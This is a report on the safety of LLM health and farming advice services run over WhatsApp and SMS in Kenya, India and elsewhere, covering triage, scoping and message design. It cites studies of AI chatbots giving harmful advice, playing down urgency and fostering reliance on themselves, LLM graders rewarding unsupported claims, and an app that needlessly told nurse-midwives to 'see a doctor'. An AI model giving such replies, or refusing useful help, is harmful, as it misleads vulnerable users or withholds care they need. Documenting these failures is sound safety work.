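# Safety of AI advice delivered over messaging apps in low-resource settings

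## How advice services on WhatsApp and SMS work

An advice service answers questions on a set subject, such as pregnancy or farming, over WhatsApp, SMS or a similar channel. Charities, companies and governments run these services, often in low-resource settings, where professionals, money, connectivity or public oversight are scarce. The organisation that runs a service, called its operator, chooses the subject, approves the source material and sets the rules for urgent cases. In early services, nurses typed the replies or the operator sent texts that experts had written in advance. Many operators now use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes its replies word by word. With an LLM, a small staff can answer thousands of questions a day, but users read many replies that no person has checked, and a user with no doctor nearby has little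 to compare them with.

### Four services and their users

Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, runs PROMPTS, which began by sending pregnant women appointment reminders by SMS. The women replied with questions, and the service now receives 15,000 questions a day, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). It is free, works on a basic phone and handles English, Swahili and Sheng, a mixture of the two spoken in Nairobi. Versions also run in Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania.

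MATRI serves pregnant women and new mothers in several Indian states over WhatsApp, in English, Hindi and Assamese. Carnegie Mellon University built it with the health-technology company Nivi, the Population Council Institute and a hospital, and it launched in January 2026. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how the service works.

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot that advises health workers instead of patients. India relies on nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), volunteers who bring basic care to their own communities. Microsoft Research and the Indian charity Khushi Baby gave the chatbot to 20 of them (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, *ASHABot*, 2024). It takes typed or spoken Hindi, and 15 nurse-midwives handle the questions it cannot answer.

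Farmer.Chat, from the development organisation Digital Green, advises farmers and government farm advisers in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria. It works through WhatsApp, Telegram and mobile apps, and accepts voice notes. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the service had reached more than 15,000 farmers and received more than 300,000 questions.

These users have few other places to ask. In Kenya 40% of pregnant women miss the recommended minimum of four check-ups, and in poorer countries visits often last under five minutes, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a trial of PROMPTS. Jacaranda's technology director, Jay Patel, told AWS (2025), the service's cloud host, that many rural Kenyans may live more than an hour from a clinic. An ASHA looks after about 1,000 people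 with three to four weeks of initial training, and her supervisor covers several villages. Kenya has one farm adviser for every 1,000 farmers by the government's count, or one for every 4,000 by other counts. The recommended ratio is one for every 400.

Privacy also matters to ASHAs, who asked the chatbot basic or embarrassing questions that they hesitated to ask a supervisor. But a chat service cannot replace a health system. Smisha Agarwal, who directs global digital health at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such services work best where functional healthcare already exists, and advice to go to hospital immediately is of little use if the hospital has no staff on duty.

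### The path of a message

Nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on the WhatsApp service of Noora Health, an Indian non-profit. A woman in the last months of pregnancy might type "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi in Roman letters for "the baby is not moving". The phrase comes from a vocabulary that Noora Health's clinicians compiled for the service. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) explains how software helps the nurses find the urgent questions.

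An SMS to an advice service travels over the mobile network to a toll-free number and then to the operator's software, without end-to-end encryption. A WhatsApp message is encrypted until it reaches the Cloud API, Meta's hosted connection between WhatsApp and organisations that use it. Meta's servers then decrypt the text and forward it to the operator, according to Meta's *Data Privacy and Security*. A newer edition, Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*, gives a storage limit of 30 days. According to Facebook's *Making It Easier to Manage Business Conversations on WhatsApp* (2020), WhatsApp does not consider a chat end-to-end encrypted when an outside vendor runs the connection for the operator, even if that vendor is Facebook.

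WhatsApp also limits when services can reply. Under Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), operators may send ordinary replies only within 24 hours of the user's last message, so a nurse who wants to check three days later whether a woman reached hospital cannot send her an ordinary message to ask. Since 1 October 2026 Meta has again charged for each of these replies, which makes one long message cheaper than three short ones.

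If the woman sent a voice note, speech-recognition software next turns it into text. Many services then translate the text. Either step can lose the meaning. In ASHABot's pilot, the speech software transcribed "Antara", an injectable contraceptive, as "Anna", and the translation step turned "ASHA", the user's job title, into the English word "hope". Noora Health translates every message into English before doing anything else with it. MATRI searches its library in the original language and uses an English version only for some safety checks and for ranking the results.

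The next step is triage, which sorts messages by how urgently the sender needs care. MATRI's software first looks for signs of the stage of pregnancy, since the same symptom can mean different things before and after birth. It then compares the text with fixed patterns for crises such as heavy bleeding, seizures or suicidal thoughts. A match does not count if a word such as "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it, so "no chest pain" raises no alarm. Taken literally, that rule would also cancel the match in "could not sleep, heavy bleeding". Messages that match no pattern get a second test, which scores how similar their meaning is to 22 descriptions of emergencies. A similarity of 0.50 counts as an emergency and 0.30 as a reason to seek care the same day.

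Two Indian services, MATRI and Noora Health, would respond differently to a pregnant woman whose baby has stopped moving. MATRI lists reduced movement in pregnancy as needing same-day attention. Noora Health's rules treat it as an emergency from the second trimester onwards, but not in the first. Both sets of rules come from clinicians, so an operator that copies another's thresholds also copies a medical judgement that its own doctors might not share.

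PROMPTS has used a risk score to order the messages waiting for staff, who worked from the highest score down. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates how likely a message is to concern each of 58 topics, multiplies each probability by a risk value that experts set for the topic, and adds the results. A message with an 80% chance of concerning a topic of risk 5 and a 20% chance of concerning one of risk 10 would score 6. Today the software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent, and these skip the AI and go straight to a nurse.

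MATRI answers urgent messages with template replies that experts wrote and that it sends unchanged. The template for medical emergencies tells the user to seek care immediately and states that the chatbot cannot give emergency advice.

Everything else goes on to retrieval, where the software finds passages in an approved library for the LLM to answer from. MATRI searches separately for matching words and similar meaning, merges the results and re-ranks them with a model trained on medical text. In a test of 100 questions, the top five passages included at least one that helped answer the question in 74% of cases, but they included only 29% of all the helpful passages. The LLM may therefore see a guideline's general advice but miss an exception given in another passage. The prompt instructs the LLM to keep to the passages, prescribe nothing and admit uncertainty.

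A final check replaces the draft answer with a template reply if the draft points to danger. The reply then goes back by the same route as the question, sometimes with a voice version. In MATRI's tests, the final check produced 160 of the 263 escalations, meaning replies that told the user to seek urgent care. Those tests used GPT-4-Turbo to write the answers, but the live service launched with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores for wording apply to a somewhat different product.

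### Who writes the answer

Services differ most in where the words on the user's screen come from.

In a scripted service, the user picks from menus or follows a decision tree, and experts have written every possible reply. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) describes Nena, a Kenyan chatbot on sexual and reproductive health that worked this way. Scripting prevents the service from sending unapproved advice, but a user whose problem is missing from the menu gets no help.

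Other services let people write freely, sort each question into a category and send the stored answer for that category. PROMPTS worked this way once software took over part of the sorting, and MATRI is replacing a system of the same kind. These services typically err by sending a correct answer to a different question. PROMPTS guarded against this by sending an automated reply only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.75 and leaving the rest to a person, according to a summary by the AAMC Center for Health Justice, part of the Association of American Medical Colleges.

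MATRI, ASHABot and Farmer.Chat write a new answer each time from an approved library. This lets them answer questions nobody anticipated, but the answers can only be as good as the library. Testers put 374 questions to ASHABot before its launch and marked nine answers inaccurate. Three of these repeated inconsistencies in government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses. ASHABot replied "I don't know" to another 75 questions. It sends such questions to several nurse-midwives and passes on the majority view.

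PROMPTS now runs on a version of Google's openly available Gemma model adapted to African languages, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, Jacaranda's entry for an innovation prize. The LLM answers common questions and passes riskier ones to nurses.

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, has no set subject and no local operator. Nobody has chosen its sources with Kenyan clinics or Assamese farms in mind, and no nurse is available to take over from it. Since January 2026 WhatsApp has barred other firms' general assistants from its business platform, except where the law requires Meta to admit them. Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that European regulators feared the rule left users with only Meta's own chatbot, and in June ordered Meta to readmit rivals. Meta now admits them in countries including Brazil, Türkiye and the EU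 members, but not in Kenya, India, South Africa or Rwanda. The rule still allows advice services, which keep to one subject.

### Kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is wrong advice, such as an incorrect dose or a pesticide that ruins a crop. When the user is a health worker, the error can also affect patients. ASHAs (community health workers in India) treated the chatbot as an authority, and its answers shaped what their patients did.

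If the software marks an urgent message as routine, the nurse who would have phoned the sender never sees it in her queue, and a missed emergency can be fatal. About 6,000 women a year die in Kenya of causes linked to pregnancy and childbirth, and NPR reports that delays in seeking care play a part in almost a third of those deaths.

False reassurance is harder to notice because every sentence in the reply may be true. Noora Health classifies burning urination in pregnancy as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. If she mentions only the burning and reads that it is common, she may still think it is nothing to worry about when a fever starts that night.

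Overly cautious advice also does harm. It can send someone to hospital needlessly, costing them a day's wages and the fare, or lead a farmer to treat a crop that did not need it. Jha and colleagues add anxiety and extra load on clinics to these harms.

Messages can also expose private matters such as abortion, HIV or a violent husband, and a woman may be using someone else's phone. *A Short Message Service (SMS) increases postpartum care-seeking behavior*, an early study of PROMPTS, found that a few women had enrolled on a partner's or neighbour's phone. If a woman writes about violence from a phone that isn't hers, the person she fears could see the helpline number sent in reply. The operator's staff, the hosting company and often the supplier of the LLM also handle the messages.

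### Measuring missed emergencies and false alarms

Two measures of how well triage works are recall, the share of real emergencies that the system flags, and precision, the share of flagged messages that are real emergencies. The table shows 100 invented messages, ten of them emergencies.

| | Real emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 78 | 79 |
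| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is 9 out of 21, or 43%. Accuracy is a misleading measure of safety. The system in the table is right about 87 messages, but one that never flagged anything would be right about 90 and miss all 10 that needed flagging.

The error rates in the table are close to MATRI's. In tests, MATRI flagged 239 of 270 cases that needed care, a recall of 88.5%, and raised 24 false alarms among 180 that did not. Its precision was 90.9%, more than twice the table's, because 60% of the test cases needed care. The share among real users is probably far smaller; Noora Health's system flags 18.7% of messages and PROMPTS about 7%. An operator that plans nurses' shifts around a precision figure should therefore ask what share of the test cases needed care.

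Both figures also depend on who decides what counts as an emergency. Two of Noora Health's clinicians labelled the same 769 messages, using the same patient details, and agreed on 83% of them.

Triage produces yes-or-no results that staff can count, but the quality of a written answer is harder to score, and expert time is short. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, an LLM that grades another system's answers against written criteria. Jha and colleagues used one to grade answers to 781 real questions. Its first versions agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. They marked down answers that admitted uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and treated advice based on Indian guidelines as mistaken. Agreement improved substantially once the team gave the judge the retrieved passages and told it to check claims against them.

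## Deciding which questions the service may answer

An operator has to decide which questions its service may answer before it can test how well the service answers them. For each kind of question, it can let the LLM answer freely from its training, restrict the LLM to an approved library, send a template reply, or decline and refer the user to a clinic, a helpline or a farm adviser. Most services mix these approaches. A woman who asks which foods contain iron can get an answer from the library, but one who reports a severe headache in the eighth month of pregnancy should get a template reply.

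MATRI, the Indian maternal-health service, uses refusals as well as its library and template replies, and it offers no diagnoses. Jha and colleagues measured how these controls affect its answers by having an LLM grade four versions of the service on the same 781 real questions, from 1 (best) to 3. Free answering scored 1.52 for correctness and 1.63 for completeness. The library and the triage step together improved correctness to 1.39 but worsened completeness to 1.74. The library without triage scored 1.57 for correctness, no better than free answering, so approved sources alone do not guarantee safer replies. Experts reviewed the 17 messages that had triggered a template, agreed with 15 of the decisions and judged the other two needless refusals.

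An operator can also limit the service to a narrow subject. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot on menstrual health in Pakistan that covers hygiene, pain and common misconceptions, and politely declines other questions. Even this short list includes hard cases, since severe cramps can be a sign of miscarriage. Users also raise problems that no list anticipates. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of three health agents on WhatsApp, mentions rumours from social media and diet advice that a user cannot follow because the canteen menu is fixed.

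A service that refuses some questions must still direct users to help in an emergency. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well LLMs keep to a set scope, includes sample instructions for a health assistant that is not allowed to diagnose. Under these instructions, the assistant answers a request for antibiotics with a fixed refusal, but tells a user with constant chest pain to call an ambulance or go to hospital.

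### Which questions draw risky answers

Topic alone is a poor guide to risk. "What causes swollen feet in pregnancy?" and "My feet are swollen, what should I take?" share a topic, but the woman who asks what to take is about to act on the reply. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that seek knowledge from questions that seek advice. The team put 222 advice-seeking questions to four public chatbots in late 2024. Depending on the chatbot, physicians rated 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Meta's Llama) of the answers as problematic, and 5% to 13% as unsafe. All four models are now old, and the team did not test knowledge-seeking questions for comparison.

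European medical-device rules make a similar distinction. According to *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), small design choices can turn a chatbot that gives general information into one that gives patient-specific medical advice. These include how directly a reply guides treatment and what the software does with health details that users volunteer. An operator in Kenya or India can consider the same choices when deciding which questions its service may answer, because a user can make a general question personal by adding one sentence.

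Researchers can use real conversations to compare types of question. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Participants exported their entire ChatGPT history, and a script on their device removed names and email addresses before the upload. The 202,590 conversations ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Software grouped them by topic, and an LLM sorted the health-related ones by purpose, which left 15,555 health conversations from 754 people. A researcher labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed with the LLM on 82.

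The LLM judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, so that OpenAI's models did not grade their own replies. It rated each reply from 1 to 7 on how likely it was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how adequate the safeguards were, then gave an overall safety score. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 ("somewhat unsafe") or lower counted as high-risk. The median conversation scored 6, but the share that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan, and more than half of the users in every country had at least one high-risk conversation.

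| Purpose of the conversation | Share of health conversations | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| General health information | 28–49% | 8–12% |
| The user's symptoms or test results | 15–18% | 33–40% |
| A condition, its medicines and care | 12–16% | 40–48% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 2–17% | 23–34% |

Across the four countries, questions about symptoms and conditions made up about a third of health conversations and were roughly four times as likely to be high-risk as requests for general information. Age and gender mattered much less, except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10.0% of men's.

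One researcher read 100 conversations from each country and classified the failures in the 128 that were high-risk. Some of these had more than one failure.

- In 61 conversations the advice was wrong or harmful. One reply advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. Another recommended paraquat, a highly toxic weedkiller, to an untrained user without any warning about protective equipment.
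- In 56, the reply failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. A user with chest pain on exertion received a list of harmless causes only.
- In 32, ChatGPT endorsed an unsafe treatment or dose, for example giving a pregnant woman specific doses without telling her to consult anyone.
- In 32, it offered or encouraged a diagnosis without adequate safeguards.
- In 32, it approved of harmful behaviour or encouraged the user to rely on it instead of on professional help.

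An operator can fix many missing referrals by adding a standard one to every reply about a symptom. Wrong advice is harder to correct and requires a better source, a better model or a narrower scope.

The researchers then rescored 5,657 of the conversations, giving the judge a profile of each user's health compiled from earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country; in India it went from 29.3% to 44.4%. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice. Heavy lifting is reasonable for most people who want more muscle tone, but one Indian user had earlier mentioned surgery on the small intestine, and for that person it risked a hernia.

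Part of the increase could come from the new instructions, which let the judge deduct a point for vulnerable users. But the criteria for likelihood, severity and safeguards did not change between rounds, and those ratings worsened too. An advice service that treats every message separately has the same limitation. Keeping a history would help, but it requires storing sensitive details, and on a shared phone the history may describe somebody else.

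The high-risk share rose at each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 4.6% to 30.4% in Nigeria. Cheaper "mini" versions did worse than the full models. GPT-5-mini's high-risk share was 30% to 41%, compared with 19% to 24% for GPT-5. The share fell to 13.8% in India and 10.0% in Nigeria for GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, but those figures come from few conversations.

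The cause is uncertain. Later models may refuse less and sustain longer conversations, which have more chances to contain a bad reply. A change in users does not explain the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, because the high-risk rate rose from 19.0% to 27.8% among the 240 people who asked both models health questions. The study concludes only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

These rates do not transfer directly to an advice service. The participants were paid online workers, mostly young and, in India and Pakistan, mostly men. Few are likely to resemble a pregnant woman with a basic phone. The main check on the judge was a researcher finding a reason for each high-risk label, which could not catch dangerous replies that the judge had passed. The data contain no health outcomes, so nobody knows how many people followed the advice or came to harm. ChatGPT is also a general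 assistant rather than a messaging-app service, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The gap between types of question is more useful to an operator than the rates, because it appeared in all four countries.

### Questions from health workers

In Rwanda, LLMs did better than local clinicians at answering community health workers' questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers to record questions about typical patients. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they were incomplete, inaudible or badly structured. General practitioners, senior nurses and five LLMs wrote answers. Senior doctors rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 measures, including agreement with medical consensus, omissions and likelihood of harm, using a scale of 1 to 5.

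All five LLMs scored higher than the clinicians. The two best, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5, and Gemini-2 outscored the GPs by an average of 0.83 points. The four LLMs that could work in Kinyarwanda also outscored the clinicians in that language. An LLM's answer cost less than half a US cent, while the team paid GPs $5.43 and nurses $3.80 per answer.

The clinicians' answers were shorter, and the raters seem to have preferred the LLMs' fuller, more structured replies. GPs scored well for leaving out irrelevant material (4.02) but poorly for including everything important (3.38). Some of the LLMs' lead may therefore come from detail that a busy health worker would not read. But the raters were right to count omissions, because they can be dangerous.

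Differences in the questions partly explain why this result differs from that of the ChatGPT study. The Rwandan health workers had a day's training in describing a case, including the patient's age, symptoms and history and what they had already tried. Nurses then removed questions that lacked the details a clinician would need. ChatGPT's users typed whatever seemed relevant to them, and the judge's ratings worsened once it had their history. A service for health workers can therefore reasonably answer a wider range of questions than a service for patients, as long as it asks for missing details.

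A strong model does not make up for a vague question. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an account by a researcher who tested chatbots with the public, warns that people who use them to understand their symptoms may be no closer to understanding them afterward.

Rutunda and colleagues tested single questions with single answers, so their scores do not cover follow-up messages or what health workers would do with the advice. An operator also could not widen the service's scope and rely on doctors to catch the errors. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, expert checks would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study's raters were paid.

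### Imperfect advice or none

The main argument for answering difficult questions is that many users have nobody else to ask. A post on HIFA, an online forum about health information, cites a charity's figure that one billion people never have access to a qualified health worker. *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (2026), an essay about Britain's health system, says that evaluators usually compare AI with an idealised clinician or an expert panel instead of the care that patients actually get. The Rwandan clinicians also set a higher standard than the care available, because they stood in for a telephone advice service that did not exist. Without such a service, a health worker might have had no answer at all.

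The argument is sound for people with no alternative, but an operator rarely knows which users those are. Some would have gone to a clinic, and a reassuring reply can keep them at home. *Generative AI use before medical visits* surveyed people in Poland who had consulted AI before a medical appointment, and 144 of 519 said they had at some point skipped a visit because an AI reply suggested they did not need one. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports a Gallup estimate that 14 million Americans had skipped a visit because of AI advice, although Gallup found that most users treat AI as a supplement to care. Both surveys come from countries with far more doctors than low-resource settings, and neither shows how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

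An invented example shows how much it matters what women would do without the service. Suppose 100 women have a danger sign, and the service correctly urges 90 of them to seek care but wrongly reassures the other ten. All ten stay at home. Among the 90, the warning persuades a third of those who would otherwise have stayed at home to seek care.

- Where 40 of the 100 would have gone to a clinic anyway, the service keeps four of them at home and sends 18 others, so attendance rises from 40 to 54.
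- Where 80 would have gone anyway, it keeps eight at home and sends six others, so attendance falls from 80 to 78.

The same service, with the same error rate, helps in a remote district but does slight harm in a town with a good clinic. An operator expanding from one to the other should reconsider which questions the service should answer, even if the software has not changed.

Refusing a question also has risks, because the user can ask a general assistant instead. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. On WhatsApp, Meta's assistant is in the same app as the service that declined. If the user switches, the service's operator does not see the reply she gets.

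A refusal can also be useless to the person who receives it. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested a prototype offline app that answers clinical questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar and has not had a field trial. The first version in effect replied "see a doctor" to 102 of 312 test cases from Kenya, although a nurse-midwife may be the only clinician on duty. Ren rewrote the instructions so that the LLM would address a clinician and give the first steps of treatment before advising referral. The number of "see a doctor" replies fell to ten, and the app's replies contained 28% of the key facts in expert answers, up from 14%.

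With these instructions, the model gave 49 potentially harmful answers instead of 40, by an LLM judge's count. That tradeoff seems good for trained staff who can spot doubtful advice, but worse for patients. It also depends on the model used. When Ren gave the same instructions to Gemma 3n, another small model, the number of answers that the judge rated dangerous rose from four to 11. Most of the dangerous answers involved wrong doses, unsuitable drugs or unsafe procedures.

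### Working out what a restriction achieves

An operator can estimate the effect of a narrower scope before writing any software. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, 700 ask for general information and 300 concern the user's symptoms or condition, which is close to the mix in the ChatGPT study. If 10% of the general answers and 40% of the symptom answers were high-risk, a service that answered everything freely would give 70 high-risk answers to general questions and 120 to symptom questions, or 190 in all. Restricting the symptom questions would address 120 of the 190 (63%) and leave the full service available for the other 70% of questions.

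The restriction also withholds 180 symptom answers that would have been acceptable. If half of the refused users then ask a general assistant that gives high-risk answers at the same 40% rate, they would receive 60 high-risk answers, compared with 120 without the restriction.

| Policy | High-risk answers from the service | High-risk answers from a general assistant | Acceptable answers that users never get |
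|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline symptom questions; nobody asks elsewhere | 70 | 0 | 180 |
| Decline symptom questions; half ask a general assistant | 70 | 60 | 90 |

The service would record 70 high-risk answers under both refusal policies, but users would receive 70 in one case and 130 in the other. To tell the two cases apart, an operator has to ask a sample of refused users what they did next.

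An operator should replace these percentages with rates from its own test questions, because the ChatGPT rates apply to whole conversations. It should also count the symptom questions that the sorting software would mistake for general ones. If the software recognised only 270 of the 300 symptom questions, the restriction would address 108 high-risk answers instead of 120.

The service can restrict a question without refusing it. For the 300 symptom questions, clinicians could write template replies to the most common complaints, each listing the danger signs and naming a place to go for care. A woman with ordinary back pain would then get some help instead of a refusal, and the operator would need clinicians only to write and update the replies.

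## Building safeguards into a chat thread

An app can keep a warning on the screen, refuse to continue until the user enters her age, and show an emergency button on every page. In a chat thread, new messages push earlier ones up the screen, and the operator has little control over how the thread looks. Operators still use chat because their users already have it, and an app would leave out many of the people they want to reach. According to *Beyond the Chat*, an article from CGAP, a group that promotes financial services for poor people, rural women have less access to smartphones and mobile internet than men. For users without a smartphone, the operator has to provide the same safeguards through messages.

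| App screen | Substitute on WhatsApp | Substitute on SMS | Basis for the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that stays in view | Danger sign in the first line, repeated later | Danger sign in the first 70 or 160 characters | Message limits and judgement |
| Required fields for age or pregnancy week | One question at a time, with reply buttons or a form | One question at a time, with numbered replies | Small US user studies; judgement for SMS |
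| Confirmation step | Age or week repeated back, with buttons | Age or week repeated back, with numbers | Judgement |
| Visible sources | Source named in the reply | Source named in the reply, if it fits | Judgement |
| Emergency button | Call button and help keyword | Help keyword | Judgement |
| Reminder or alert | Follow-up message | Follow-up message | Judgement |
| Separate logins | Asking whom the question concerns | Asking whom the question concerns | Judgement |

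### How much fits in a message

A single SMS holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet, or 70 if it contains anything else, such as Hindi script or an emoji. The mobile network splits a longer text into parts. Each part holds 153 characters, or 67 if the text contains non-Latin characters, because it also carries the data the phone needs to put the parts in order, according to AWS's *SMS character limits*. Some phones and carriers display the parts as one message and others as several.

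Suppose a reply is 320 characters long and ends with the sentence "If you bleed, go to hospital now." In the Latin alphabet it takes three parts, because two parts hold only 306 characters, and the third part contains only "hospital now." If that part arrives late, or the user stops reading after the second, she misses the most important instruction. A reply of the same length in Hindi script takes five parts, with the last 52 characters in the fifth. Some carriers may cap a message at five parts or fewer, according to Deutsche Telekom's *messaging character limits*, so the end of a Hindi reply is also most at risk of never arriving.

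| Length of reply | Parts in the basic Latin alphabet | Parts in other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 characters | 1 | 1 |
| 150 characters | 1 | 3 |
| 320 characters | 3 | 5 |
| 600 characters | 4 | 9 |

A single character can move a reply from the middle column to the right-hand one. Twilio's *How long can a message be?* gives the example of a text editor that changes a straight quotation mark into a curly one. This can also happen in Swahili, where some words contain an apostrophe, such as "ng'ombe" (cow). A 150-character reply containing that word would take one part with a straight apostrophe and three with a curly one. The operator's software can replace such characters just before sending.

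WhatsApp allows much longer messages, but phone screens are still small. The WhatsApp services tested in *SIM-UT* had a 600-character limit. MedGemma, Google's medical model, tended to write long, structured answers and needed further instructions even after the developers introduced the limit. In the Pakistani menstrual health project, women skimmed ChatGPT's long replies in design workshops, and the researchers then limited their own chatbot to 120 words.

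Meta does not guarantee that WhatsApp messages arrive in the order they were sent, according to its *Service messages*. If a long answer is split into several messages, "do not take it if you are pregnant" could appear above the name of the medicine. To keep the order, the software has to wait for confirmation that each message has arrived before it sends the next. Putting the medicine and the exception in a single message avoids the problem.

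### Warnings that scroll away

Warnings in a chat thread scroll out of view as the conversation continues. For example, a pregnant woman might ask about a headache and be told that blurred vision is a reason to go to hospital. If she then asks three questions about food, the warning may be several screens up when her vision blurs that evening. The operator's main substitute for a warning that stays on screen is to put the danger sign and the action before the explanation, and to repeat the warning whenever the user returns to the symptom.

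WhatsApp messages with reply buttons can carry a footer of up to 60 characters, which can act somewhat like a fixed warning. For example, "Bleeding, fits or severe headache? Go to hospital now." is 54 characters long. The operator can put this footer under every question, but users may then stop reading it.

Most research on warnings attached to advice concerns general disclaimers, such as "this is not medical advice", and gives little reason to rely on them. *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on AI medical advice, found that disclaimers had mixed effects on people's willingness to seek a second opinion, depending on the symptoms described. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 mostly well-educated people to rate short pieces of advice with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant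 difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. Participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.26 for a banner at the top, so the question probably did not measure what it was meant to. Some participants also took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

Neither experiment tested an instruction that gives the reader something specific to do, such as "go to hospital if your vision blurs". The recommendation to put such an instruction first is a judgement based on how phones display and split messages. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue for active safeguards, such as software that detects a crisis or checks a medicine against the user's condition, instead of disclaimers alone.

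### Asking for missing details

Many messages leave out details needed to answer them. *Script Gap* (2025) describes a sample of 3,153 messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers sent to an Indian WhatsApp service. Its triage labels are emergency, non-emergency and, for messages that cannot be sorted into either, "insufficient information".

Jha and colleagues explain that when the wording of a message does not show whether it concerns a pregnancy, a new mother or a newborn, MATRI treats it as being about a pregnancy. Under MATRI's rules, fever with poor feeding is an emergency in a newborn. If a mother types "fever since yesterday, will not drink" without the word "baby", the software could apply the rules for a pregnant woman instead.

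An app would avoid this with a required field. On WhatsApp, the operator can send a form that opens inside the chat, which Meta calls a Flow, or a question with reply buttons. According to Meta's *Interactive reply buttons messages*, a question can have up to three buttons with labels of up to 20 characters each, so "Me, pregnant", "Me, after birth" and "My baby" would fit. A list can offer ten choices. Meta's *Sending Interactive Messages* reports that chatbots with buttons and lists achieved significantly higher response rates than text-only ones, but it gives no figures, and Meta sells the service. On SMS, the user types a number. The software can misread a "2" that means two days or answers the previous question, so it should ask one question at a time and wait for the reply.

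*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on having a chatbot ask questions before it answers. It reports four studies at Google with people in the United States who had real health questions. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered, and all ten replied to its questions. In the second, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Others had not noticed the questions or thought they were rhetorical.

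The fourth study gave 130 people two chatbots in random order. One asked specific questions in most of its first replies, and participants found it more helpful and better suited to their situation. However, they had no clear preference for which chatbot to use for a future question. The chatbot that asked questions also displayed its answers in a separate column beside the questions, which WhatsApp cannot do. The study did not measure whether the advice was safer.

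The contrast between the first two studies is the most useful result for a chat thread. A service should send each question as a short message of its own. "Any bleeding, and how long have you had the pain?" invites the reply "yes", which could refer to either half. The respiratory service in SIM-UT, which screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme, asks one to three questions before it decides. Each additional question gives the user another chance to stop replying. If the first message already contains a danger sign, the service should send the warning at once and ask its questions afterwards.

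### Repeating the answer back

A woman who counts her pregnancy in months may answer "5" when asked how many weeks pregnant she is. If she then reports that the baby has stopped moving, Noora Health's rules, which depend on the trimester, would classify this emergency as a routine question because they would place her at five weeks instead of five months.

On an app, a summary page before the final button might catch an error. In a chat thread, the service can send "You are 5 weeks pregnant. Is that right?" with yes and no buttons, or with "Reply 1 for yes, 2 for no" on SMS. It is better to ask only when the number changes the advice, because a user who has to confirm every detail will soon tap yes without reading.

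Checking the pregnancy week matters more once the service stores it. MATRI prioritises the pregnancy week stored on its platform over clues in the message, which is sensible if the record is right. After a miscarriage, an early birth or a change of user, the record is wrong and can override what the woman has just typed. An operator could have the service repeat the stored week back to her whenever it conflicts with her message.

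This safeguard rests on judgement. It is cheap to test, because the operator can count how often users answer no.

### Showing the source and offering help

An app can show a source beside each answer so that users can tell the health ministry's advice from the LLM's own output. A link helps only if the user can open it. In the colleges where the Pakistani project ran, students used discounted data packages that covered WhatsApp and other social apps but not ordinary web browsing. A short line such as "Source: Ministry of Health" uses no extra data.

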